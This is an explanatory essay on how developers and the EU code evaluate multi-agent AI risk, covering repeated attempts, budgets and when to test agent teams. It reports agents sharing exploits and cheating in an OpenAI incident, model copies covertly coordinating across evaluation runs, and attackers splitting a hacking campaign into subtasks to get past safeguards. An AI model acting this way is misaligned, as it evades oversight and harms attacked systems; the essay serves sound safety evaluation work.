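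OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company runs quick tests often and thorough ones less often, but its ratings also depend on judgment. In 2026, OpenAI combined test results with expert assessments before announcing that it "cannot rule out" cybersecurity abilities at the framework's highest level, "critical". It had rated earlier models one level lower, at "high". In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

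Two of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include a budget. One concerns what a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, could do with the model to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The other is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. One agent can't do the work of a whole research staff, so meeting this threshold would take many copies, and a test of one agent gives only indirect evidence of what they could do together.

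Anthropic's policy has no rule on scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to plan) or on how many agents a test should use. The first version, from 2023, called for using 1% of compute on elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a more general requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. Version 3.4, from July 2026, commits the company to "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, but does not specify a method.

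### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose a systemic risk. These are mainly the most advanced models, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that less advanced ones may also qualify because of their reach, scalability or scaffolding. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice or in other ways. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

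The code's rules on elicitation, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, are more specific than Anthropic's:

- *Attackers.* Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model.
- *Customers.* Tests must match the way people are expected to use the model, with equivalent scaffolding or tools. This includes uses that the developer is planning and, where relevant, uses that already exist for similar models.
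- *Resources.* Testers need enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeated runs. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.
- *Safety margin.* When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for the possibility that their tests understated the model's abilities.

The code also lists parallel operation and interactions with other AI systems as possible sources of risk, along with tendencies to collude or come into conflict with them. But its rules for evaluations don't mention testing several agents together, so a developer could argue that testing one well-equipped agent is enough. That argument is hard to make for models with a built-in team mode, which some OpenAI and Anthropic models now have, because working in teams is part of their expected use.

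### Three different questions

Disputes about agent groups often mix up three questions, which need different comparisons.

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Does organizing agents into a team add capability at equal compute? | The team with one agent, or with unconnected attempts, on the same budget |
| How much can someone achieve with a budget they could really afford? | The best available method with the danger threshold |
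| How fast can they do it? | The time needed with the time defenders have to respond |

Most experiments on agent teams compare a team with a single agent given equal compute, and they often find no advantage for the team. A group of agents may still be more dangerous than one agent tested on a typical budget, because even one agent with the group's budget may be far more dangerous than the single agent in a typical test.

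### Repeated attempts with a checker

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a practice computer system in one attempt, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If each break-in attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% for five attempts and 88% for 20. The agents never exchange a message, so no collective intelligence is involved. The attacker only needs to recognize success, which is easy here because a break-in either works or doesn't.

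Without such a check, the attacker has 20 results and doesn't know which to trust. A vote helps little if the wrong attempts tend to agree. With only two possible answers, the right one would win a majority of the 20 votes less than one time in a million. In the best case, every wrong answer is different, so two right answers win, but the vote still succeeds only about 61% of the time. For a long plan or a program, there may be no matching answers to count.

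When correct results are rare, most of the results that an imperfect check accepts can also be wrong. Suppose a check accepts every correct result and 5% of the wrong ones. If 10% of attempts are correct, 69% of accepted results will be correct, but that share falls to 2% if only 0.1% of attempts are correct. Repeated attempts are therefore a greater concern for software attacks, where a computer can easily test each result, than for biological weapons, where a real test would take skilled laboratory work.

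In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI said its models' ability to work on their own for longer was opening the way to brute-force attacks, which rely on trying many possibilities. Scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Those figures compare different models, so they don't show how much of the increase came from working for longer.

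The 88% figure assumes that all targets are equally hard. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time on half of the targets and never on the rest, its average is still 10%, but it would break into only 49% of all targets with 20 attempts at each. Assessors should therefore report success rates for each task as well as the average. An attacker who can choose among many targets will care most about the easy ones.

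### Why a small test can miss a large risk

The EU code describes a non-state attack as comparable to the work of about ten experienced professionals over several months, with up to €1 million to spend. It uses this description for protecting models against theft, but the description also gives a rough idea of a realistic budget and is a sensible starting point for estimating what attackers could do with a model.

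If such a group spends a tenth of its money on a model and each attempt costs €50, it can make 2,000 attempts. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and a way to check the results, the group will succeed at least once about 86% of the time. A developer who makes 100 attempts will see no successes 90% of the time and may conclude that the model can't do the task.

More testing narrows the gap but can't close it. To show with 95% confidence that 2,000 attempts have less than a 10% chance of producing a success, the developer would need about 57,000 failures in a row. It is more practical to test each step of the task separately, where successes are common enough to count, and then estimate the chance of completing all the steps. Such estimates are uncertain, which is a good reason for the safety margin in the EU code.

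Besides using computing power, a failed attempt against a live system may alert its owner, so 2,000 attempts may not be possible. But if the attacker can get a copy of the software, the agents can practise on it in private and then use only the method that works.

Running attempts in parallel also saves time. If one attempt takes six hours, 20 attempts take five days in sequence but only six hours in parallel, at about the same total cost. If a defender needs two days to repair a flaw, that difference could decide whether the attack succeeds, even though the group is no more capable than one agent.

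### What researchers disagree about

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". They point out that developers build and test systems in isolation, although those systems will soon interact. Harmless components might also combine into something harmful. They want evaluators to test groups for new or improved abilities, including manipulation, collusion and getting around safeguards, and they want studies of how well these tests match real use.

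Hammond and colleagues wrote about what groups could do, so their argument doesn't depend on teams usually beating single agents. The equal-budget experiments make it less plausible that dangerous abilities appear just because copies of a model talk to each other. They provide much less evidence about groups whose members have different information, tools or access rights. For example, if a system requires two passwords, two agents with one each can open it when neither could alone, however capable they are.

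Anderson (2026) argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also published the report by Hammond and colleagues. Apart from some basic tests in the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards, a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena. Tests of a single agent might bring out the same worrying behaviour in that agent, but they can't show how a larger group would develop.

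Anderson's main evidence is the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, where agents used exploits that others had shared and so may have succeeded where they would otherwise have failed. Anderson concedes that coordinated and independent agents found similar numbers of software flaws per token in Anthropic's experiment, but expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, for two reasons. Working in parallel lets an attacker do more before defenders respond. Agents could also prompt one another to look for a particular weakness and then combine several weaknesses into one attack.

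The argument about parallel work is sound, but it concerns speed rather than capability. The claim that agents would combine weaknesses better as a group is about capability at equal compute, but Anderson supports it with reasoning, not an experiment. A single agent with notes from every part of the search might combine the weaknesses just as well. Anderson's complaint about missing tests holds whichever is true, because only those tests can settle the question.

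Naam doubts that groups add much, and is mainly responding to predictions that millions of agents could improve AI so quickly that it becomes superintelligent. In Naam's reading of the data, more agents solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. As a related sign of diminishing returns, Naam notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Naam acknowledges that there is little data on large groups and that the conclusion may change.

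The token figures don't isolate the effect of adding agents, because experiments also need computing power and time, which may have been the limit. The general point about diminishing returns is much stronger, and the arithmetic of repeated attempts supports it. In the break-in example, the first 20 attempts raise the chance of success to 88%, and another 20 add only 11 percentage points. But the first 20 are already enough for an attacker, so someone can pass a danger threshold even when returns diminish steeply.

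Naam's doubts matter most for problems that a model has practically no chance of solving in any single attempt, so repeated attempts help little. Even for these problems, some caution is warranted. The blog's introduction to Naam's essay notes that many people attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, to a large swarm of agents. That result shows what a strong model with a very large budget can achieve, though not that the swarm's organization was necessary.

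### Groups that behave worse without being more able

Risk also depends on propensity, which is what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the two separately. It makes one claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others about the harm to expect from misalignment. Putting models in a group could change the assessment of harm from misalignment without changing the assessment of capabilities.

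Anderson cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organizations of agents often behaved more unethically than the same model did as a single agent. In the OpenAI incident, one agent justified continuing the attack in its reasoning by noting that its peers were already taking part. This looks like peer influence, though the group may also have attracted agents that would have behaved badly anyway. Anderson points out that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

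Agents in a group can also fail together. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents and each has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving in any given run. If the failures are independent, about one agent will misbehave in a typical run, and the others might notice. If the failures all depend on the same trigger, such as a misleading file in a shared code repository, all 1,000 agents will misbehave in about one run out of 1,000, and none will in the rest. Testing one agent at a time would show the same 0.1% rate in both cases.

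Anderson expects correlated failures of this kind and thinks Anthropic's report, though generally thoughtful, underestimates them. An agent's monitor should therefore be a different model, ideally from a different family, so that the same trigger is less likely to affect both.

Safeguards can also fail when agents work in groups. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and had other Claude agents carry them out. Each agent saw too little of the campaign to recognize the attack. Dividing the work gave the hackers access to abilities that the safeguards should have blocked, though it didn't make the model more capable. Testing whether an agent refuses the complete task wouldn't have revealed this problem.

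### When to test a group

Assessors should usually begin with one well-equipped agent, allow repeated attempts, and measure its success at several budgets up to what a realistic attacker could afford. This takes less work than designing a team, and it provides the control that a team test needs anyway. If this agent crosses the danger threshold, a team test can't change the capability rating, though the test may still be worth running to learn about speed or behaviour.

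A multi-agent test is worth its cost when the single agent falls short of the threshold and at least one of these conditions holds:

- The result is close enough to the threshold that a moderate gain would cross it.
- The task divides into parts that agents can work on at the same time, like the tasks on which teams gained most in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.
- The agent sometimes succeeds at each step but never completes all of them in one run, so agents that share partial results might finish the task.
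- Different agents will have different information, tools or permissions.

Whatever a single agent scores, developers should run a group test if they plan to deploy many agents in a shared environment, if they sell a team mode, or if their safeguards depend on one agent seeing the whole task.

Assessors also need to confirm that agents tested alone are not coordinating with other agents. Anderson describes tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. When agents coordinate this way, the test measures a group instead of independent attempts, and its results can't be meaningfully compared with a team's.

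### Which results should change a risk rating

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve half of 40 hacking exercises for at most €10,000 each. A single attempt at each exercise costs €500 per exercise and solves 4 of them. Twenty checked attempts at each exercise solve 22, and a team with the same budget solves 21. The team does no better than repeated attempts, but both exceed the threshold of 20, so the model's risk rating should rise. A developer who tested only one attempt per exercise, or who asked only whether the team was better, would have missed this.

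| Result | Effect on the risk rating |
|---|---|
| Only the team reaches the threshold, on an affordable budget | Raise the capability rating |
| Repeated attempts reach the threshold and the team does no better | Raise the capability rating because of the budget |
| The team reaches the same result much sooner | Raise the rating if defenders would run out of time |
| The team does worse than one agent | Leave the rating unchanged |
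| The group behaves worse but is no more able | Leave the capability rating and reassess the risk of deploying groups |
| Dividing up the task defeats the safeguards | Stop relying on those safeguards in the assessment |

A poor result for a team shouldn't lower the risk rating, because an attacker can use one agent instead, and the testers may have built a bad team. A good result deserves more weight, but a small gain on a few exercises could be chance, so it should lead to a larger test. If the decision can't wait for that test, the safety margin should cover the uncertainty.

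Developers can run these tests only on agents they control. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases: one organization runs all the agents, several organizations run them under shared rules, or the agents meet on the open internet. In the last two cases, no single organization can test or control the whole group. They are also concerned that populations of agents could acquire collective abilities that nobody approved, and they list multi-agent evaluation among the methods that still need work. Until those methods exist, a developer's risk rating can cover what one customer or attacker might do with the company's own models, but not what might happen when those models interact with everyone else's.
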